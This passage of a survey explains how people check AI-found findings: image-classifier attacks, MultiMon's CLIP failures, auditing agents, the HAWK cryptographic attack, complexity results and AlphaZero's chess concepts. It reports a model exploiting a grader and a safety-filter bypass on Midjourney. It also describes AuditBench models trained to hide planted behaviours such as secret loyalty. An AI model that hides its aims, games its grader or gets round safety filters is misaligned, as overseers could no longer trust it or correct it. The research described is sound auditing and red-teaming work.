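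Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, measured success rates by automating the choice of picture. Their program ran 265,457 images, almost all of them ordinary pictures, through the classifier and selected those that produced internal activity similar to what the artificial patches produced. It excluded pictures in which the classifier already detected the target class, tested the 300 closest matches and kept the best ten. The method reproduced all nine copy/paste attacks that the team knew of from earlier work on the same image collection.

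The program then attacked 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tends to confuse, choosing ten pictures to paste in for each pair. Of these 50,000 pictures, 6.9 per cent caused the intended mistake at least half the time. The figure was higher, 10.4 per cent, for pieces cut from pictures of the target class, but those results were less informative, because adding part of a carton would be expected to make a classifier label an image as a carton. The program found that pasting in a cat made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, presumably because cats often appear with cartons in its training pictures. People still had to look at the ten pictures for each pair and identify what they had in common.

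The method almost never worked between unrelated classes. In 100 attacks meant to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 ordinary pictures succeeded at least half the time, although the artificial patches usually did. Either the program chose the wrong pictures, or much of the patches' effect came from something other than the objects they resembled. Someone who had seen only the patches could have given them convincing names and been wrong about why they worked.

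### MultiMon: descriptions that produce new failures

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a language model to name the pattern that a group of failures shares. Its system, MultiMon, looks for faults in CLIP, a model that many image generators use to turn a prompt into an embedding. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" get nearly the same embedding, a generator that relies on it will produce much the same image for both, and at least one image will be wrong. MultiMon can therefore find failures without generating any images.

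One such search compares all the sentences in a large collection, such as SNLI, and keeps the 150 pairs that are most similar according to CLIP but have different meanings according to a second model. GPT-4 reads these pairs and describes general types of failure, such as ignoring negation or confusing "few" with "many". It then writes 82 new pairs from each description.

GPT-4 found 14 types of failure. For 12 of them, CLIP represented at least half of the new pairs too similarly, and for seven, at least three-quarters. To check whether this mattered in practice, two of the researchers judged pictures from four image generators without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80 per cent of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20 per cent when the process started from randomly chosen sentences instead of failures.

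When the team asked GPT-4 for CLIP's failures without showing it the 150 pairs, it named only two of the 14, and 29.3 per cent of the new pairs succeeded. This suggests that GPT-4 hadn't mainly been recalling weaknesses described in earlier papers. The descriptions also worked on subjects that the original sentences didn't cover. When the team asked for examples about Pokémon Go, a game newer than both collections, 66.9 per cent succeeded.

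People could use the descriptions too. The researchers combined two of them to write many prompts by hand that passed the safety filter of Midjourney, an image generator, but produced pictures the filter was supposed to prevent. This took less than ten minutes, and they told the company before publishing. This clearly shows people producing new instances, although the researchers had built the system that produced the descriptions and did not report how many of their attempts failed.

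### How to check an auditing agent's description

Language-model agents can investigate another model and report its faults in words. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how often such reports are right by using models with deliberately planted faults. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigator agent questioned each model and made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

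This check requires knowing the answer in advance. An overseer of a real model would receive ten guesses without knowing which, if any, was correct.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an alternative that relies on human judgment. Agents flag suspicious responses and draft a report, and an auditor confirms or dismisses each flag before editing the report. The auditor can judge whether a description fits a particular response, but that doesn't show that the same failure will happen again.

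*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether failures recur in AI agents that carry out tasks such as editing code or analysing data. For each failure, a language model writes down what the agent did wrong, at what point, under which condition, and what it should have done. For example, an agent may add up a column of figures correctly but stop without saving the report. The system then builds new tasks that keep the suspected condition and change the rest, such as a database query whose result the agent has to save in another format. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake.

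The system tested 119 explanations in this way.

| Result on new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of tasks | 20 |
| Mistake recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Mistake never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, about half never recurred and only a fifth met the researchers' standard for a general habit of the agent. Yet when two people compared 30 failures with the system's descriptions of them, they accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions on average. These figures can't be compared exactly because they come from different checks on different items, but they suggest that a description can fit one failure well and still be of little use in predicting the next.

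An explanation that doesn't recur in the new tasks may still be right about the original failure, which could have depended on a detail of that task. The new tasks can also be faulty. After automatic checks, a reviewing model rejected another 638 candidate tasks, most often because an agent could get credit without doing the work. LongCat's model exploited the same kind of gap in its grader.

Some wrong explanations can also pass a test that only checks whether the failure recurs. A driver who thought the faulty car park was free only for red vans could park a red van there every night without discovering the mistake. Huang and colleagues' new tasks all keep the suspected condition, so they don't test whether the agent would make the same mistake without it. When describing a group of failures, *ProbeLLM* (2026), an earlier system for plain language models, at least retrieves nearby cases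 that the model got right.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that investigates what an image model relies on and writes a description of it. To test the description, a separate language model uses it to write prompts for an image generator, which makes one set of new pictures that should get high scores from the image model and another that should get low scores. If the scores don't separate as expected, the agent revises its description and tries again. It usually settles on a description after two to four rounds.

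In one case the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings. New pictures showed that the high scores occurred when a child was playing with the bear, so the agent looked for a better explanation. It also found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that a version of YOLOv8 trained for self-driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An overseer can act on the YOLOv8 finding immediately by testing the system on people who cross elsewhere.

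The same kind of check can help prevent reward hacking by finding biases in a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine descriptions of such biases, and found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often prefers answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) filters its explanations with counterfactuals, which are altered answers that show whether the described feature affects the score. It identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers, including one towards prestigious-sounding language. Retraining on examples built from these biases made the reward models more robust.

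Even a description that passes in both directions may be incomplete. Li and colleagues built ten test models that each relied on two features. When a model needed both features, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either feature was enough, the agent found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A developer who fixed only the reported feature would leave the other one working.

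## Cryptography: AI-found attacks handed to expert reviewers

An attack on a cryptographic scheme can be much easier to check than an auditing agent's description of a fault, which is hard to check without already knowing the answer. A successful attack may produce a secret key that anyone can test. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models found such an attack, along with mathematical results that nobody could test by running a program. Experts had to decide whether the findings were correct and what they implied.

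### What a signature scheme promises

A phone that downloads a software update must check that the update comes from the manufacturer. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature, a string of numbers that depends on both the key and the update. The phone checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may have. A signature scheme is the set of procedures for making keys, signing and checking. An attacker who can work out the secret key from the public one can sign malware in the manufacturer's name.

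Key strength measures how much work the best known attack takes. A strength of 128 bits means about 2¹²⁸ basic steps, and each extra bit doubles the work. Halving the strength to 64 bits would cut the attack time on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second from about 11 trillion years to 18 seconds.

Designers usually can't prove that no faster attack exists, so they prove that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that HAWK, the scheme Claude attacked, had a correct proof of this kind. The attack solved the underlying problem, which was easier than the designers had estimated.

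The main evidence that such a problem is hard is that capable people have tried to solve it quickly and failed. This is why the US standards agency NIST invites attacks on the schemes it is considering. Liu (2025) did so on its behalf in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. The evidence is weaker for a new problem because fewer people have studied it. A participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that HAWK's security assumptions were "relatively novel".

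### Sixty hours on HAWK

In 2022, a European team introduced HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It is fast, and its signatures are only 555 bytes. It had survived two years of expert review by May 2026, when NIST admitted it to a third round of evaluation.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview worked on HAWK with mathematical software and a library of published papers. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two agents investigated the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

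The agents began with a long review of the literature. People had already done much of the work. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's assumptions, and the designers reworded the assumption to exclude it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then showed that knowing a symmetry of a suitable kind would halve HAWK's bits of security, but left open whether an attacker could find one.

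### The attack in three steps

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's secret key is a set of vectors that generates a simple grid, and the public key reveals only the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

In two dimensions, the secret vectors might be (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives the three numbers in the public key: 5 for the first vector with itself, 2 for the second with itself, and 3 for the first with the second. An attacker needs any whole-number vectors that give the same three numbers, such as (1, 2) and (1, 1). The smallest version, HAWK-256, uses 512 dimensions, which is far too many for trial and error.

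HAWK keeps its keys short by writing them as a small table of expressions such as 3 + 5ζ + 2ζ², where ζ is a symbol that obeys ζ²⁵⁶ = −1. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns this expression into 3 − 5ζ + 2ζ². The replacement preserves addition and multiplication, so an equation that held before still holds afterwards. The attack on HAWK-256 in Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* compares the secret key *B* with *B*′, the version after the replacement.

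1. Let *V* be the table that turns *B* into *B*′ when the two are multiplied. The attacker knows neither *B* nor *B*′, but can use the public key to write down equations that *V* must satisfy. The solutions form a new lattice with only 256 dimensions, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors.
2. Find all 258 shortest vectors. The new lattice is nearly a plain grid, so the attacker can use an algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, which reduces the hard part of the search to 129 dimensions.
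3. Two of the 258 vectors, *V* and −*V*, pass a simple odd-or-even test. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns either of them into a working key.

Earlier attacks on related problems had replaced ζ with 1/ζ instead. The same construction would then give a lattice with 384 dimensions.

Only the first step is new, since the other two rely on published human work. Saarinen (2026) writes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's team knew most of the ingredients well. Van Gent agrees, saying in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing.

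Straznickas and Weis also explain that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, another lattice-based signature scheme. The attack needs a second replacement besides 1/ζ, which some number systems don't have. A designer can use this condition to judge other schemes without running the attack on each.

### How much weaker HAWK became

Anthropic describes the attack as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The estimated costs give a more detailed picture.

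| Version | Best earlier attack | New attack | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 37% |

The attack on HAWK reduces the number of dimensions in which the attacker has to find shortest vectors by 39 to 45 percent. The designers had estimated 211, 452 and 940 dimensions for the three versions, and the attack needs 129, 257 and 513. No version lost half its bits of security, and the two larger ones are still impractical to attack. HAWK would need keys about twice as large to regain its strength, which would remove much of its appeal.

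### Checking the attack

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published program should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. A sceptic can therefore generate a pair of keys, give the program only the public one, and see whether the key it returns works. This does not directly test the attack on larger versions of HAWK, so reviewers have to check the mathematics and the estimates of how much computation those attacks need.

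According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had received the attack weeks earlier, so the 17 hours don't measure how long the checking took.

Ducas told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that "this time, an attack succeeded". Ducas thinks the attack showed that the team had pushed the design too far in pursuit of efficiency, not that the underlying mathematics had failed. HAWK can still be made secure, but would then be too inefficient to compete. Ducas also thinks the last step of an attack is often easier than finding the right direction. According to the article, a person reached similar results later the same week.

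Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check. Mythos Preview had found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they had to learn the cryptography first.

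Reviewers also used AI to check human work. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) described a potentially devastating attack that relied on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with Claude and GPT models. A test of the attack's doubtful part succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of HAWK with *n* = 8, and in none of 51 attempts with *n* = 16 (HAWK-256 has *n* = 256).

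The second result is weak evidence by itself, since there is about a 70 per cent chance that 51 attempts would all fail even at the earlier success rate. But Saarinen also traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and argued that the number of attempts needed grows much faster than the paper claimed. Cong Ling, one of the attack's authors, later acknowledged that colleagues using AI had found that one of the assumptions was invalid.

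### Two hypotheses refuted

Theoretical computer scientists had relied on the same kind of evidence as HAWK's designers. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

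Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note Bill Gasarch wrote two years earlier about why people believed this. Many people had tried and failed, which Gasarch called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. Gasarch also regretted the lack of a theorem like the one that supports the belief that P ≠ NP by showing that a fast solution to one problem would give fast solutions to a vast class of others.

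Both hypotheses were disproved in October 2026. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens without human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to two specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who describe it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The paper gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in *n*^1.9992 steps and the shortest-path problem in *n*^2.9995.

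The improvement has no practical use yet. Even ignoring the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, *n*^1.9992 is half of *n*² only when *n* is around 2¹²⁵⁰, a number with 377 digits. But the hypotheses had ruled out any exponent below 2.

The algorithm works with two lists of *N* sets each, whose members all come from a pool of *D* items, with *D* much smaller than *N*. A table with a row for each set on the first list and a column for each set on the second can record how many members each pair has in common. Researchers already knew how to turn 3SUM into questions about at most *N*²/√*D* selected entries in this table. Computing those entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and filling in the whole table takes at least *N*². The new algorithm computes them in about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps.

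The algorithm starts from a known method for filling in the whole table, which repeatedly splits the task into smaller ones. It skips any smaller task that none of the selected entries needs. This would save little if each entry needed its own tasks, so most of the proof shows how much the entries' tasks overlap.

### What the specialists changed

Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the central algorithm but changed its parameters and presentation. They avoided the abstract language usual in this field and began with Volker Strassen's well-known method for multiplying matrices, so that non-specialists could follow the argument. The model had devised its own way of connecting the algorithm to one of the older problems. They replaced it with already published connections, which made it clear that dozens of other problems also now had faster algorithms. Unlike the model's algorithm, theirs makes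 no random choices.

They also extended the model's work, which assumed that the selected entries were known in advance. Their version prepares the data once and then answers questions as they arrive. They used it to refute parts of three other conjectures.

After the paper was finished, Anthropic used an internal model to prove the paper's main results in Lean, including those for 3SUM and shortest paths. The formal proof does not cover the version that answers questions as they arrive or the three conjectures, so a reader who wants to be sure of those has to check the paper's arguments.

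As with HAWK, people had come close. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried skipping unneeded work in this way, but with other formulas that lacked the right structure.

The specialists could also explain what the result leaves open. Many problems are known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, but not known to be equivalent to it. One example is deciding whether any three of *n* points lie on a line. A faster algorithm for 3SUM does not speed up these problems, but it removes a reason to think they are hard. Gasarch suggested a new hypothesis, that 3SUM can't be solved in fewer than about *n*^1.5 steps.

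### Reusing the idea

Nine days after the first paper, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, reduced the central trick to one formula. Suppose that an entry of the table is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂, which normally takes two multiplications. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. Then, for any numbers *x* and *y*, the entry equals

Σ [(*x*₁ + *pⱼ*)(*yⱼ* + *qⱼ*) + (*x*₂ − *pⱼ*)*yⱼ*] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

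where the sum runs over *j* = 1, 2 and 3. This takes seven multiplications, which looks worse. But because the *x* and *y* values can be anything, Karingula and Lovett choose them so that the six products inside the sum also serve other entries. If each of the six serves 81 entries, an entry needs on average only 6/81 of a shared multiplication and one of its own, or about 1.07 instead of two. Their version gives weaker exponents, but a reader can check the formula with a pencil.

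Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172*, improved the algorithm itself, using a different starting formula and less wasteful connections between the problems to lower the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945. Majdoddin also investigated which other problems the method can solve. In one family, the task is to pick one string from each of three lists so that the letters at every position fit a fixed rule. For every rule with a two-letter alphabet, either the method gives a faster algorithm or the problem is hard under another hypothesis that the new algorithm does not affect. With four letters, some cases remain undecided.

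Neither paper shows what people can do with the idea without AI help. Karingula and Lovett directed the work and refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex, after a large group of AI agents had explored possible simplifications. Majdoddin chose the research questions and decided which statements to include, while publicly available Claude models searched for the proofs and drafted the text.

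## Chess: an experiment in teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Four of the world's best chess players have tried to learn ideas from AlphaZero and then use them without its help. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its ideas are not exploits, because a good chess idea should work against anyone, not just an opponent with a particular fault. But the researchers tested how well people did both before and after seeing what the machine had found, which no one did in the other cases, including Pelrine's study of the adversary's games.

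*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. Chess players had already looked for patterns in AlphaZero's games, but people tend to interpret the games in terms of what they already know, so the researchers searched the program's network instead.

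### Finding an idea inside the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's network, even though it had trained without human games. They started with concepts that people had already named, but Schut and colleagues needed a method that would work for unnamed ones.

The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. The activations in one layer form a long list of numbers, *z*, and a concept is another list of the same length, *v*. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives *v* · *z*, which is high when the concept is strongly present in a position. For example, if one activation rose whenever White controlled more space, a *v* with a 1 in that activation's place and zeros everywhere else would measure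 White's space.

Nobody can supply labelled examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own search, which rates one line of play above the others. If a concept motivates that line, the positions along it should contain more of the concept than the positions along a worse line. In its simplest form, the method is to

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

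where *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the best line, *z*ₜ⁻ for those after *t* moves of a worse line, and *T* for the number of moves compared. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small tends to turn most of the numbers into zeros, which removes whatever the concept doesn't need.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which were (3, 2) after the first move of the best line and (1, 2) after the first move of the worse one. The second activation is the same in both, so it can't help to distinguish them. The smallest *v* that puts the best line ahead by 1 is (0.5, 0). (Taken literally, the formula also allows a *v* made up entirely of zeros, so a working version needs some minimum lead like this one.)

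For plans that aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can fit a single pair of lines, so they compared the best line with several worse ones that branched off at different points.

The researchers looked for difficult ideas by choosing positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other. They also chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games also spanned more directions in the layer that produces the policy, but by a smaller margin, and two layers in between showed almost no difference.

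Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also found that a chess network's later layers match human concepts less closely than its early ones. They studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers.

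### Two filters

Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were of little use. Some applied only to the position they came from, and others represented ideas people already had.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions in which the same inequalities held. They then selected a copy of AlphaZero's network from earlier in its training that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained this copy to imitate the finished network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

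Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies trained on a concept's positions improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, these copies chose AlphaZero's move as often as a network with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. They also did better on random positions than the copies trained on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

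The second filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from the main directions in human games, then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games, and calculated

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every number of directions they used. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

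Novelty in this sense is relative to a sample of games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play may count as new. A familiar idea may also count as new because AlphaZero uses it in unfamiliar positions. Schut and colleagues accept this second point, but argue that knowing when to use an old idea can be new knowledge.

### Giving up a queen because of one pawn

In one of the study's positions, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The only apparent effect of going to g5 first is that Black has moved a pawn.

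The reason appears four moves later. After some captures in the centre, White's queen is on d4. Black moves a knight, which opens a line for a bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

White is better after giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop, even though players usually count the queen as nine points and the other two pieces as six together. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White would be losing if that pawn had never moved, which shows that the sacrifice depends on this one detail.

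According to the method, a second position illustrates the same concept. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king to gain space and open up the position. The grandmaster missed this idea too.

In both positions, a quiet move improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. They also calculated how the concept relates to named concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links suggest what to look for in the positions but are far from defining the concept.

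### The four grandmasters

All four participants hold or have held a world championship title. Each received three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. The experiment had three stages.

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search had rated best.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

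The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages. They never named or described a concept, so the players could learn only from the positions and moves.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
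| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as only 6 points, which would match a score of 7 out of 16. Either way, all four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to almost half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept behind the queen sacrifice, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

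### How much the scores prove

The players solved 11 more puzzles in total across the 13 concepts, an average gain of 0.85 per concept. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain far beyond chance, but this figure looks too small. The changes would vary least if scores rose by two puzzles on five concepts, rose by one on three and fell by one on two. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain is still more than twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. A cruder test ignores the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

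The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the old copies of AlphaZero's network, which were compared with copies trained on random positions. Studying any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have helped the grandmasters as much. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but think this is less likely with players this strong, who routinely look for such moves.

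That reply is only partly convincing. The first player got all 12 of the initial puzzles wrong and then saw AlphaZero's answers. Anyone who had done that would learn that the natural move was usually wrong in this experiment, and could do better in the last stage just by distrusting it. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

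Because the players studied different concepts, we can't tell from the table who learned best. The fourth player may have had harder concepts, or ones with less left to learn. The puzzles were divided randomly, so the last stage wasn't systematically easier than the first, but with four puzzles per concept, luck could easily have made it easier.

Another complication is that the scoring treats AlphaZero's move as the right answer. AlphaZero is so much stronger than people that agreeing with it usually means playing better. But Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people can also take advantage of an opponent who is tired or short of time. A grandmaster might therefore have good practical reasons to choose another move. The scores measure how far the players adopted AlphaZero's choices, and the study did not test whether they later won more games.

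Schut and colleagues themselves call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

### What the players found hard

The grandmasters liked the ideas but struggled to find them. One described the puzzles as "very complicated", and another, even after seeing the solution, called a move a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also said some moves were not natural.

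Schut and colleagues think the players' difficulty lay mainly in seeing that an idea applied. Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a piece are standard techniques, but people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position and may not consider them elsewhere. AlphaZero developed its own associations. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches play more readily from one side of the board to the other.

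In a third position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

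The teaching method may have made the concepts harder to learn. The players had only a fixed amount of time to study them, and they could see AlphaZero's preferred line but couldn't try their own move and see how AlphaZero would answer it. The player who put the bishop on e3 immediately might have learned most by trying the queen sacrifice from there and watching it fail. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this kind of interaction and giving players more time. They also list overthinking among the factors that may have affected the players' scores.

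### Go professionals after AlphaGo

A much larger body of evidence comes from Go, where professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo to score each one:

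quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates a 55 per cent chance of winning with its own move and 52 per cent with the player's, the player's move scores 97. KataGo can misjudge positions, as the ring attack shows, but such positions are too rare to distort an average over millions of moves.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs became available in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in their collection.

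Before the change, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10. But only one move per game counts as novel, so the extra half-point adds less than 0.01 to the average over 60 moves. If novelty explains much of the overall improvement, it must have worked indirectly, for example by encouraging players to rethink their other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement at all.

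They put more effort into ruling out the possibility that professionals were simply memorising the programs' moves, and tested it in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. Quality also rose among the other 60 per cent.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every known sequence, so players could hardly have memorised what came next. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
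- Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to their collection, dated just before AlphaGo's win. A player who copied one of these sequences would no longer count as novel, but the rise in novelty barely changed.

The tests show that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Professionals may have learned general principles from the programs, or may just have practised more because of them. Either would produce these results.

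There was also no comparison group, since AlphaGo's games became available to every professional at the same time. The long flat period before 2016 makes a coincidence less likely, but other evidence suggests that Go had begun to change earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. When this dependence is strong, a move in one place affects several others. It was fairly stable in professional games from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than the best humans. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. AlphaGo may therefore have accelerated a change that was already under way.

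Professionals have not fully mastered the style of play they have adopted. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle of the game as fights accumulate, while those of the strong programs seem to stay low. They also cite earlier work that found players converging on fewer patterns, so the novelty Shin and colleagues measured may not mean that professional play has become more varied overall.

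### Experiments with a comparison group

Two experiments from 2025 have the comparison groups that the chess and Go studies lack, although their participants were not elite experts. In one, the network puzzle of Brinkmann and colleagues, last-generation players in the groups that had started with machine players still scored an average of 229 points more than those in the all-human groups (95 per cent interval 72 to 407).

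In that experiment, learners saw how well five earlier players had scored and chose one to learn from. In the first generation after the machines, 90 per cent chose a machine. When the researchers simulated learners who copied someone at random, the machines' lasting benefit disappeared. People therefore need some way to recognise a better strategy as well as the ability to learn it. The grandmasters didn't have to recognise one, because the chess researchers told them which moves were AlphaZero's. But what they had to learn was much harder than the best strategy in the network puzzle, which fits into a short sentence.

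The other experiment tested how much control learners should have over a machine's help. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that 216 chess club members trained at home for 12 weeks. They had at least a year of prior training, and about half were 18 or younger. Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview* that they played against a chess program set to their own level, and an app gave them automatic tips in critical positions. One group could also ask the app for the best move.

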